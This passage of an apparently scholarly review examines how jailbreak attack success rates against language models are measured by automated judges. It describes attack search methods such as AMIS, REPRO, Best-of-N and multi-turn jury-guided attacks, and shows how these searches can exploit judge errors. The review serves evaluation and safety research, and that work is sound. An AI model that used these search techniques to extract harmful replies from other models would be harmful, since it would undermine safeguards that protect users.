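The link between search and metric is harder to see in AMIS, an attack that Koo, Kim and Kim (2025) introduced in *Align to Misalign*, because GPT-4o-mini does both jobs but with different prompts. During the search, it scores each reply from 1 to 10 using a written scoring guide, and an attacker model uses the highest-scoring prompts to write new ones. For the ASR, GPT-4o-mini gives a separate yes-or-no judgment on whether the attack succeeded.

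Between rounds, however, AMIS revises the scoring guide. It compares each score s with the yes-or-no verdict on the same reply:

alignment = 100 × (1 − |s − s\*| / 9)

Here s\* is 10 if the verdict is yes and 1 if it is no. GPT-4o-mini then writes a new guide meant to raise the average alignment. The verdicts, which Koo and colleagues treat as ground truth, come from the same model and the same question that later produce the published ASR. Suppose GPT-4o-mini wrongly answers yes to a harmless reply. A guide then gets an alignment of 100 if it leads the in-loop judge to score the reply 10, and 0 if it leads to the correct score of 1. The tuning therefore favors guides that make the in-loop judge repeat the reporting judge's mistakes.

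Tuning the guide barely changed the ASR against Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 50 requests from the AdvBench benchmark, the ASR was 86% with a fixed guide and 88% with a tuned one, a difference of one request. The average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which suggests that tuning mainly made the replies more specific and convincing. When the yes-or-no question used to count successes also guided the search, the ASR was only 80%, probably because a bare yes or no gives the search so little information about which failures came close.

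The number of attempts may matter more. AMIS counts a behaviour as a success if GPT-4o-mini answers yes to at least one reply, and its default settings allow 125 newly written prompts per behaviour. If the judge wrongly accepted 0.2% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent, a behaviour that the target never fulfils would have a 22% chance of counting as a success. Longer searches also raised the rates of rival attacks. In the main comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, PAIR reached 28% and AMIS 100%, but PAIR reached 94% when Koo and colleagues let it run for longer in a separate cost comparison.

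GPT-4o-mini produced all the main ASR figures, and Koo and colleagues report no human check of them. They suggest using several judges or human review in future work. People might well disagree about some of the successes. In one shown in the paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku explains how a lottery scam works and ends with advice on how to avoid it.

They did repeat the grading with HarmBench's instructions, which the search had not used, though again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On AdvBench, AMIS fell from 88% to 72% against Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 100% to 94% against Claude Sonnet 4. It still had the highest rate on every target in that benchmark. The average changes over the five targets, in percentage points, show a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss:

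| Attack | Where its prompts come from | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIS | search guided by GPT-4o-mini | −5.2 | −1.0 |
| PAIR | search guided by GPT-4o-mini | −8.4 | −3.8 |
| TAP | search guided by GPT-4o-mini | −10.4 | −5.2 |
| SeqAR | characters learned on other requests | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| PAP | fixed set of 40 persuasion prompts | −3.2 | +7.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | library of strategies released earlier | +2.4 | +3.0 |
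| None | original requests | +1.2 | +4.8 |

Under the new instructions, the three attacks that GPT-4o-mini had guided on these requests all scored lower on both benchmarks, while the unaltered requests scored higher. If the new instructions were simply stricter, all the scores should have fallen. The pattern fits a search that selects for replies that GPT-4o-mini accepts too easily under the original question. It also fits a difference in definitions, since harmful content in fiction or hypothetical scenarios explicitly counts under the original question, and an attacker that keeps rewriting a request may often turn to such scenarios. Because GPT-4o-mini graded the replies both times, errors that it makes under either set of instructions don't show up.

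Other evidence suggests that a search gains little from using the same model as scorer and reporting judge. Koo and colleagues reran AMIS against Claude 3.5 Haiku with different models in the two roles. With GPT-4o-mini as scorer, the ASR was 88% when it was also the reporting judge, 86% when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge and 80% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. Using one model for both roles gave 70% with Llama and 74% with Claude. If matching the two roles helped much, those two pairs should have done better than the mixed ones. The quality of the scorer seems to matter more than whether it matches the judge. But each pairing was a new search, so the judges were not rating the same replies, and every run still used the reporting judge's verdicts to tune the scoring.

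Koo and colleagues also examined harmless replies that received high scores. For a request about making a bomb, the search ended with a plan for a fireworks display, and the guide scored this kind of reply at around 9 out of 10. They attribute such errors to alarming keywords, subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, and a step-by-step layout. They could identify these cases because the yes-or-no verdict was no. If GPT-4o-mini had misjudged a harmless reply on both questions, the reply would have been counted as a success.

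### How much of a gain is harm

Both papers establish that a new attack obtains more acceptances from a given judge than older attacks do. To get from there to a gain in harm, one has to assume something about the judge's errors. If its recall r and false-positive rate f are the same on both attacks' final replies, then:

reported gain = (r − f) × true gain

A shared judge would then understate the improvement, and any judge better than chance would at least rank the two attacks correctly. But an attack that maximises the judge's score can easily raise f.

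GCG's reported success rate on Llama 3 8B is 35% with the old objective and 73% with the new one, but the real gain depends on how often the judge wrongly accepts harmless replies. Suppose the judge has 90% recall for both objectives and a 10% false-positive rate for the old one. The true rate for the old objective is then 31%. The true rate for the new objective would be 79% if its false-positive rate were also 10%, 66% if it were 40%, and 32% if it were 65%, which would leave almost no real gain. The success of the tailored openings makes a 65% false-positive rate unlikely for Llama 3 8B, but there is no similar evidence for the circuit-breaker model.

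Only gold labels on the final replies can narrow the range. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which classes the attack as "explicit judge hacking", supplies human labels for replies from the attack that a judge accepted. Geisler and colleagues would have had few replies to label where it mattered most, because the 23% on the circuit-breaker model comes from just 46 replies.

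## What changes when a second automated judge grades the same attacks

Researchers who doubt a reported attack success rate can have another automated judge grade the same replies. If the second judge counts fewer successes, part of the difference would have appeared on any set of replies, and the rest arises because the search selected replies that the first judge accepts. Regrading the saved replies measures the total difference but doesn't separate the two parts.

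### Judges that played no part in the attack

Ordinary disagreement between judges is easiest to see when none of them influenced the search. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 AdvBench requests, and had eight evaluators grade the same 2,080 replies. One attack was GCG with a small computing budget, and the other edits the target's internal processing to suppress refusals. Wan also labelled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3.

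The table gives each evaluator's ASR for GCG and compares its verdicts with those labels. The last four rows show GPT-4o with different grading instructions, some of which state what counts as harm.

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | Other replies accepted (of 992) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 69% |
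| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| Scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| Yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 76% |
| Scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 63% |
| Yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 83% |

The rates look similar, between 1.9% and 7.7%, but the evaluators often accept different replies. Of the 1,040 replies, all eight evaluators accepted only 10 and all eight rejected 918. They disagreed on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 real successes. Even for the most precise evaluator, one in six accepted replies was not a real success, although no search had selected for its errors. Real successes were so rare that a few mistaken acceptances made up a large share of what each evaluator accepted.

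The false-positive rates run from 0.6% to 4.5%, on targets that mostly refused. The earlier illustrations of repeated tries assumed 0.2%. At 0.6%, a search with 100 independent tries would record a false success on about 45% of the behaviours that the target never fulfils. These rates depend on one person's labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than as the truth.

The two evaluators disagree about which model is safer. HarmBench's classifier rates Llama 2 as more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, OpenAI's service gives the reverse ranking, and the human labels show almost no difference. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI's service receives only the reply, not the request. It flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human labels don't count as successes,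 and 32 of them contained a standard refusal phrase. Most of these refusals answered requests about bombs or other weapons, and the service apparently flagged them for their subject. Only the gap under OpenAI's service, which rests on these misread refusals, remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The refusal-suppressing attack had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than GCG under all eight evaluators, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Its ASR ranged from 66% to 97% across evaluators, and nobody labelled the replies it elicited by hand.

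Some of this disagreement is about definitions. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service flagged it for violence, while HarmBench's classifier treated it as parody. The score required for success also matters. Wan and colleagues found an ASR of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more on one five-point scale, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score, as some earlier work does.

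Researchers often don't choose these definitions deliberately. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which report an ASR. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the grading model, and 23 gave none. Thirteen used human annotation, sometimes alongside automated judges. A second judge may therefore disagree with the first simply because it applies a different definition, and the paper may not give enough information to tell.

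### A search that stops when its own judge says yes

The attack in *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) keeps a population of 24 prompts, has a small language model rewrite and combine the better ones, and sends the results to the target. Qwen3-8B is the only judge and grades every reply. Its verdicts help determine which prompts stay in the population, the search ends at the first reply it accepts, and the published attack success rate (ASR) counts the replies it accepts. The ASR is 100% on AdvBench for all 36 targets, including GPT-5-nano, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also 100% on JailbreakBench for four targets and on HarmBench for eleven.

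Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that the judge's mistakes accumulate in this figure because the search never rechecks a reply that the judge has wrongly accepted, whereas under a fixed budget the mistakes could partly average out. They add that a claim of 100% is correct only if the judge made no false acceptances. The figure also can't be used to rank the 36 models, since they all get the same score.

Mistakes can spread between behaviours as well. REPRO stores prompts that worked and uses up to eight of them to start later searches. It also keeps a running record of which rewriting strategies succeeded. Qwen3-8B judges success in both cases, so a prompt it wrongly grades as a success can be used to start the search for another behaviour, where it may make the same mistake on a similar reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed mention the stored prompts as a reason not to treat the 36 results as independent, but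 they don't discuss this effect.

In the runs with surviving query logs, which cover 211 behaviours, the median search took 24 queries, so the first population was usually enough. The longest took 5,589. If the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a behaviour the attack could not actually elicit would have about a 5% chance of being counted as solved within 24 independent tries, and would almost certainly be counted as solved within 5,589. Judging errors are therefore most likely to matter for the behaviours that resisted longest, which an attack must solve to raise a high ASR to 100%.

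### Which of REPRO's judges was stricter

To test whether Qwen3-8B was too lenient, Alotaibi and Ahmed had Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 grade the same 365 saved replies under the same instructions. They conclude that Qwen3 was the strictest of the three, so using either of the others would raise the reported attack success rate. They call this their strongest evidence that false acceptances were not widespread.

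Their own table of counts shows the opposite:

| Judges compared | Both accept | Only the first accepts | Only the second accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPT-4 | 183 | 54 | 6 | 122 |
| Qwen3, Mistral | 214 | 23 | 9 | 119 |
| GPT-4, Mistral | 178 | 11 | 45 | 131 |

According to the table's labels, Qwen3 accepted 237 replies, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189. The text reverses the first two rows, describing the first as 54 replies that GPT-4 accepted and Qwen3 rejected.

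These readings can be checked by addition, because each judge appears in two rows and graded the same 365 replies both times. With the labels as printed, Qwen3 accepted 237 replies in both of its rows, GPT-4 accepted 189 in both and Mistral accepted 223 in both. If the two middle columns were swapped, as the text implies, Qwen3 would have accepted 189 replies in the first row and 223 in the second. Swapping them in only one or two rows also produces a contradiction. The published agreement statistics can't show which reading is right, because they are the same either way.

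The table's codes for acceptance and refusal are much more likely to be right as labelled than to be reversed throughout, which is the one other explanation that would make the text correct. If they were reversed, Qwen3 would be the strictest judge, and the totals would still match across rows, at 128 for Qwen3, 176 for GPT-4 and 142 for Mistral. But Alotaibi and Ahmed drew the sample so that 70% of the replies were successes. Qwen3 accepted 65% of the replies with the codes as labelled, and would have accepted only 35% if they were reversed. The version dated October 11, 2026 contains both the table and the contrary text.

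On that reading, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that Qwen3 accepted, or 23%, and Mistral rejected 23, or 10%. The three rows together also imply that GPT-4 and Mistral agreed in rejecting between 12 and 18 of the 237, or 5% to 8%. If the sample were typical of the replies counted in the 100% ASR, regrading would lower the ASR to about 77% under GPT-4 and 90% under Mistral.

The sample of 365 replies may not be typical. It covers only five of the 36 targets, and 233 of the replies come from GPT-4o-mini, including 200 from an experiment on the attack's components rather than from the main evaluation. The sample also includes failed attempts by design, so the drop from 237 to 189 acceptances is not itself a change in ASR. Only the replies that Qwen3 accepted matter for ASR, and some of those may not have ended a search.

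GPT-4 also makes mistakes, so the share of Qwen3's acceptances that it rejects can differ from the share that are false. Suppose GPT-4 recognises 80% of harmful replies and rejects 80% of Qwen3's false acceptances. A rejection rate of 23% would then mean that about 5% of Qwen3's acceptances were false. If GPT-4 instead recognises 90% of harmful replies but repeats half of Qwen3's mistakes, the same rejection rate would mean that about 32% were false. Both sets of assumptions are invented but plausible, and the cross-check can't distinguish between them.

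Agreement varied widely between groups of replies. All three judges agreed on 97% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to AdvBench requests, but on only 77% of its replies to JailbreakBench requests. The median search in the logged runs took 24 queries on AdvBench and 66 on JailbreakBench. This is consistent with longer searches ending in more doubtful successes, but the requests also differ, and the AdvBench group has only 33 replies. Search length also doesn't fully explain the variation, because agreement was lowest for Grok 4.1 Fast, at 61% of replies, even though its median search also took 24 queries.

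The cross-check can't show how much of the disagreement the search caused. Measuring that would require the same three judges to grade replies from an attack that Qwen3 had not guided. When Geisler and colleagues made this kind of comparison, the gap between the two classifiers was much wider on replies from the search that one of them had guided.

### A perfect score under other instructions

Alotaibi and Ahmed regraded the successes on JailbreakBench and HarmBench with each benchmark's own grading instructions, and every one still counted as a success. The published results cover 400 successes on JailbreakBench and 2,200 on HarmBench.

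The agreement is too high to be reassuring. An independent judge that recognised 95% of harmful replies would reject about 130 of 2,600 even if every one were harmful. Mu's Qwen judge, which also used JailbreakBench's instructions, missed a quarter of the harmful replies. GPT-4 and Mistral rejected 23% and 10% of the replies Qwen3 had accepted, even though they followed the same instructions as Qwen3, so one would expect a different model with different instructions to reject at least some.

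Most likely, Qwen3-8B applied the new instructions itself. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't name the model, though it does make clear that the check used neither benchmark's own judge. If Qwen3-8B regraded the attacks it had accepted, the check shows that its verdicts don't depend much on the wording of the instructions, but gives little evidence about whether a different model would agree.

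Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the weakness mainly to regrading only replies that Qwen3 had already accepted. Those are the right replies for estimating a false-discovery rate, as long as the second judge makes different mistakes. But the search kept them because Qwen3 graded them as successes, so a second judge's accuracy on ordinary replies may not carry over to them. They say a judge kept out of the search, together with human labels on the same replies, would settle the question.

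The paper also includes one exchange to show that the successes are real. When asked for material on automated computer attacks, a small DeepSeek model begins by discussing where to start and describing one common software flaw in general terms. The published text ends before anything a reader could use.

### Whether a visible score gives an upper bound

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) replaced the single judge with a jury of three models from different families. One grades the reply against a checklist, another challenges the verdict and the third defends it. The final score comes from a majority vote on each checklist item. The attack is a conversation of up to 15 turns. The jury's scores help decide when to move on and which tactics to drop, and the same jury decides whether the attack succeeded.

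Shen and colleagues ran the attack three times on six targets, with seven requests per target. The attack success rate was between 97.6% and 100% when a reply had to meet only one of three critical conditions (complete, real and usable detail), and between 66.7% and 78.6% when it had to meet all three. Both ranges come from the same jury votes, so the gap of 19 to 33 points is due only to the definition. A stricter definition can remove vague replies from the count, but the jury still decides which replies meet it.

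Because the attacker sees the jury's scores, Shen and colleagues treat their attack success rate (ASR) as an upper bound on what an attacker who saw only the target's replies could achieve. They also acknowledge that the attack may exploit quirks of the jury instead of real weaknesses in the target.

Feedback gives an attacker an advantage because it helps to identify tactics that nearly worked. If the jury were always right, an attacker that used its scores well should do at least as well as one without them, and the upper bound would be reasonable. But a false acceptance is a failed attack counted as a success. Lowering the ASR to allow for the attacker's extra information would not correct for this error, because the same jury would also inflate a blind attacker's ASR.

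The ASR can also be too low to serve as an upper bound on real harm. A person who wants instructions can check whether a reply contains them. This attacker can't see the jury's scores but may well be a better judge than the jury, and can keep going after a worthless reply that would have ended the automated attack. The ASR also misses harmful replies that the jury fails to recognise, and it covers only this attack's tactics and turn limit. It is best read as how often this jury scored this attack as successful, and it doesn't bound harm from above or below.

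The little evidence on the jury's accuracy suggests that false acceptances could be common. On 34 replies labelled by people, the jury missed one of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly accepted 5 of the 14 harmless ones (about 36%). With so few replies, the true rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from roughly 16% to 61%. The final phase of the conversation normally allows three attempts. If all three produced harmless replies, the jury would have nearly a three in four chance of wrongly accepting at least one, assuming a 36% rate and independent errors. Shen and colleagues treat the 34 replies as a sanity check and recommend human spot checks before anyone reads the overall ASR as real harm. They leave a separate grading judge to future work, so there are no verdicts from a second judge on these conversations.

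### Changing the judge before the search

A researcher can change the judge and run the attack again instead of regrading saved replies. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) does this with three small models as judges, Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B. Each model graded replies in three ways: by answering a plain yes-or-no question about whether the reply complied, by applying StrongREJECT's instructions, and by playing what the paper calls a semantic reconstruction game.

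In the game, the model is first given only the reply and writes the request that the reply would answer, leaving out anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. It then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. Finally, it compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks whichever asks for the same thing as the original request, or neither. The reply counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of these comparisons. A refusal usually loses because it provides nothing to reconstruct.

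Davis and colleagues ran four attacks against Qwen2-7B, with 50 attempts each. They say that every attack used the grading model as its in-loop judge, with a separate run for each model. Only for PAIR do they describe the judge scoring each round. PAP rewrites a request once, and I-GCG and SlotGCG follow the target's gradients. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR from the three grading models, with the spread in points:

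| Attack | In-loop scoring described | Plain question | StrongREJECT | Reconstruction game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | every round | 8–84% (76) | 26–92% (66) | 64–86% (22) |
| PAP | none | 0–64% (64) | 6–52% (46) | 18–34% (16) |
| I-GCG | none | 6–88% (82) | 22–50% (28) | 36–48% (12) |
| SlotGCG | none | 4–78% (74) | 40–74% (34) | 42–70% (28) |

A fifth attack, HERETIC, changes the target's weights. When testing it, Davis and colleagues varied the target instead of the judge, so its spreads of 52 to 60 points don't belong in the comparison.

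Most of the 82-point spread probably comes from judges that fail to recognise success, rather than from inflated counts. Davis and colleagues also asked the same three models the plain question about the same 596 HarmBench replies, which people had already labelled. No search was running. People considered 45% of the replies harmful, while Gemma labelled 36% harmful, Ministral 3% and Qwen 1%. Qwen's 6% for I-GCG is therefore no more trustworthy than Gemma's 88%. The spreads under the plain question are also about as large for the gradient attacks as for PAIR, which suggests that they come mainly from grading and much less from steering.

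The grader's instructions can matter as much as the model. Each grading model had its own run, so the three methods apparently graded the same PAIR replies within that run. With Qwen as the grader, the ASR on those 50 replies was 8% under the plain question, 86% in the game and 92% under StrongREJECT's instructions.

The game had the narrowest spread for every attack and reported a lower ASR than each attack's original evaluator. Davis and colleagues regard the lower ASR as a useful correction to inflated rates. But the game missed between 29% and 61% of the harmful replies in the labelled HarmBench data, so it would report a lower ASR even if the original figures were right. For I-GCG, the original evaluator gave 78%, while the game gave 42% with Gemma, 48% with Qwen and 36% with Ministral. Correcting for each model's error rates on the labelled replies would put the true rate at 55%, 71%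 and 92% respectively. Those error rates may not apply to I-GCG's replies, but the corrected figures fall on both sides of 78%, so they don't clearly show that the original rate was inflated.

One result hints that steering changed the replies. Under the plain question, Ministral's ASR was 68% for PAIR, but only 2% for PAP, 10% for I-GCG and 12% for SlotGCG. Ministral also guided PAIR's search by rating each reply from 1 to 10 for how fully it complied, which is close to the plain question. The search may have learned to produce replies that Ministral counts as successes. It may also have found replies that were more harmful, because Ministral's ASR in the game was 64% for PAIR and no more than 42% for the others. Qwen doesn't show the same pattern, since its ASR under the plain question stayed at 8% even when it guided the search.

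If all three models had graded the replies from all three PAIR runs, the results could separate these explanations. Replies that satisfied Ministral without being harmful would score much lower when Gemma graded them, while harmful replies would not. Davis and colleagues report only the grades from the model that guided each run, so a difference between two runs could come from the replies, the grading or both.

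## Human audits of the outputs that judges accepted

When two automated judges disagree about a reply, a person who reads it can often tell which judge is wrong. Reading is slow, so an audit may cover only the replies that the judge accepted, which are the ones that count towards the attack success rate (ASR). Such an audit measures the judge's precision, but it can't measure recall because nobody reads the replies that the judge rejected.

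### An attack whose developers read every success

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) audited the attack they introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The attack makes random changes to a request, such as changing capitalization, and keeps sending new versions until the judge accepts a reply or the attack reaches its limit, which is 10,000 attempts for text. The judge was GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading instructions. Because repeated sampling can exploit an imperfect judge, Hughes and colleagues read every reply that GPT-4o flagged and removed the false successes from the ASR.

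The search also had rules meant to keep it from ending on a false acceptance. A reply couldn't count if it had 50 words or fewer, barely differed from the request, or contained phrases typical of a target trying to decode a puzzle. False acceptances still got through, including replies in which the target asked clarifying questions, described an image instead of following the text in it, or unscrambled the request and stopped there.

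Hughes and colleagues list a "false positive rate" for each target without stating what it is a share of. It is probably the number of flagged replies that the reviewers rejected, divided by either the number of flagged replies or all 159 behaviours. The last column below covers both readings. The rate can't be the share of harmless replies that GPT-4o accepts, because if GPT-4o accepted 43% of them, almost every search would have ended within a few attempts.

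| Target (text attack) | Listed rate | ASR after human review | Implied ASR without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 89% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 78% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 50% | 53–55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| Cygnet (a commercial model with several defences) | 20% | 67% | 84–87% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 43% | 52% | 91–95% |

Human review hardly changed the attack success rates (ASR) for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it lowered the rate for Llama with circuit breakers by about 40 points. Without review, circuit breakers would have seemed to lower Llama's ASR by 5 to 9 points instead of 42, and the defended model would have looked slightly easier to break than GPT-4o. This pattern is expected, because when real successes are rare, a search is more likely to find an output the judge wrongly accepts before it finds a real success.

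The 40-point gap is an imprecise measure of inflation. Each search ended at the first acceptance, even a false one, so a longer search might have elicited some of the behaviours that the reviewers marked as failures. Hughes and colleagues make this point about the apparent plateau in some of their results. But their filters had already removed the most common errors, and the reviewers counted a reply as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if incomplete. The gap would have been wider without the filters or with a stricter standard for success. The reviewers had also developed the attack.

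The REINFORCE attack's ASR of 23% on the same circuit-breaker model came from 46 accepted replies that nobody had audited. If human readers rejected the same proportion of them as in the audit above, the ASR would fall to about 13%. This is only a rough estimate because the attack and the judge were different.

A judge can make many errors after much less searching. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of a translation attack on Vicuna 7B, a scorer picked one of four replies to each of 50 requests, and a trained classifier counted 40 of the selected replies as successes. The researchers read all 50 and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Since the classifier rejected only 10 replies, at least 21 of the 40 successes were restatements.

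### Labels for 6,642 accepted replies

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues audited five attacks, including Best-of-N, PAIR, GCG and the REINFORCE version of GCG. They used 100 HarmBench behaviours and four open-weight targets: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. The small trained version of StrongREJECT scored each reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only replies that scored above 0.5. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling those would have used up the budget without finding many errors.

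The labelling scale runs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (complies fully and without meaningful reservations), and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and used a commercial service, Labelbox, for the other 4,272. Labelbox's labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

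The most important number in the audit is StrongREJECT's precision, and the paper reports it inconsistently. It lists 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts are almost certainly right. According to the paper, the number of replies falls at each step of the scale from 1 to 5, so the top three levels can't hold more than 60% of them, which rules out 78%. Fewer than a quarter of the replies that StrongREJECT accepted were therefore harmful by these labels.

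The pooled figure doesn't seem to be low mainly because one attack produced many worthless replies. For some tests, Schwinn and colleagues built a balanced set of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target. If they did this by discarding the surplus, they matched 1,373 of the 1,437 harmful replies with a harmless one from the same combination. Harmless replies must then have been in the majority, or close to it, in nearly every combination.

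On one target, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate when StrongREJECT judged the replies, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. That correction suits a search that stops at the first accepted reply, but it understates the success of an attacker who keeps searching. If each accepted reply has a 22% chance of being harmful, and these chances are independent, five accepted replies have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several accepted replies per behaviour. The reversal shows that much of the claimed success was unproven, but it doesn't show that Best-of-N is a weak attack.

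Hughes and colleagues found few false successes for the same attack on most of their text targets. They used a much larger judge than a 2-billion-parameter classifier, extra filters, and a generous definition of success. Their targets were mostly commercial models, which may also handle scrambled requests better than a model the size of Gemma 3 1B.

The design is less useful for comparing attacks that used a judge with attacks that didn't. Schwinn and colleagues group the attacks by how they use a judge but put PAIR with those that get no feedback from one. Their own description of PAIR includes such feedback, and the original attack depends on it. This makes any difference between the groups harder to see.

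### Why the accuracy looks like a coin flip

The paper takes its title from a different result. On the balanced set, several automated judges agreed with the human labels only about half the time. For replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on the larger Gemma model.

Much of this follows from how the researchers chose the replies. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that a judge accepts 90 of those along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The judge is right on 90% of all replies, but only half of the 180 it accepted are harmful, so its accuracy on those is 50%. StrongREJECT accepted every reply in the balanced set, so it would score exactly 50% there whatever its overall accuracy. A second judge will also score about 50% if it mostly agrees with StrongREJECT.

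The results for direct requests support this reading. HarmBench's classifier did as badly on these requests as on many of the attacks. Nobody had rewritten them to raise a judge's score, so a search that exploits the judge can't explain the classifier's errors there.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids some of the problem because it doesn't depend on the judge's threshold. It is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge, another safety judge, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks, so changing the threshold would not have made it good at separating harmful replies from harmless ones. The filter still makes the task harder than usual, because it removes the plain refusals that any judge would score low.

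The REINFORCE version of GCG produced the lowest of these values and ordinary GCG the highest. This would be expected if rewarding an attack for one judge's approval made its replies harder for other judges to classify. But chance could explain much of the gap, because the balanced set averages only about 140 replies per combination and these are the highest and lowest of five results for one judge on one target.

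### Judges that agree and are wrong

Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often make the same mistakes. They measured a judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% on the whole balanced set to 17% on these replies, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. If the judges had been guessing at random, their mistakes would have been unrelated, so both figures would have stayed about the same, and a panel of them would rarely have been unanimous.

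They also measured agreement with what they call a concordance score:

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the fraction of judges that label a reply harmful. The concordance score is 1 when the judges are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. Across the 100 behaviours, average concordance didn't reliably predict accuracy. On several behaviours the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Averages of several judges' scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

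This weakens the case for validating an attack by having another automated judge confirm its successes. Agreement between judges can still be informative when the replies haven't been filtered. In Wan and colleagues' unfiltered set, at least 98% of the unanimous verdicts matched the human labels, and nearly all of those verdicts were rejections. Keeping only the replies that one judge has accepted removes the easy rejections and leaves a set that includes the harmless replies similar judges are most likely to accept by mistake.

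Schwinn and colleagues built two datasets from these patterns. JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies on which at most one judge was right. ReliableBench keeps the 41 behaviours that judges handled best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. This improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the behaviours by measured accuracy, and some would have scored highest by luck even if all 100 were equally hard to judge. Some of the gain held across different attacks and targets, which suggests that part of it is real.

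### Harm ratings as the search goes on

Schwinn and colleagues also compared replies from early and late in each search. They found that human ratings of harm stayed largely flat, and suggest that attacks may be optimising for quirks of the judge instead of harm.

The filter is a simpler explanation, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix. Every labelled reply had already passed StrongREJECT, which removes most refusals, so the ratings start high and have little room to rise. An attack could become far more effective without changing the curve. Suppose it raised the share of replies that StrongREJECT accepts from 2% to 60%, and a fifth of the accepted replies were harmful both before and after. The curve would be flat, but the share of all replies that were harmful would have risen from 0.4% to 12%. That fits the appendix's suggestion that attacks mainly break down refusals and don't make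 the resulting content worse.

Judges' scores didn't rise consistently during the search either. If the attacks had increasingly exploited the judges' errors, the scores would probably have risen while human ratings stayed flat. But the filter would partly hide such a trend, since every reply already had a high StrongREJECT score.

The flat curve is mildly reassuring about the judge's precision. If steering had raised the judge's errors faster than real harm, late acceptances would have been harmful less often than early ones, and these ratings show no clear decline. They don't show whether precision falls as a search runs out of vulnerable behaviours. Someone would have to follow the first accepted reply for each behaviour to find that out.

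### The same replies under four judges

Judges look quite different on replies that nobody selected for their approval. Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on the 596 HarmBench replies that Davis and colleagues also used. Three annotators had labelled each reply, and the majority verdict is the gold label. The replies come from many models and attack methods, but not from a search against HarmBench's classifier. Annotators considered 270 of them harmful, or 45%. The published rates imply these counts:

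| Judge | Replies accepted | Of those, harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 263 | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi 3.5 mini, prompted | 216 | 175 | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 50 | 47 | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, prompted | 18 | 16 | 88.9% | 5.9% |

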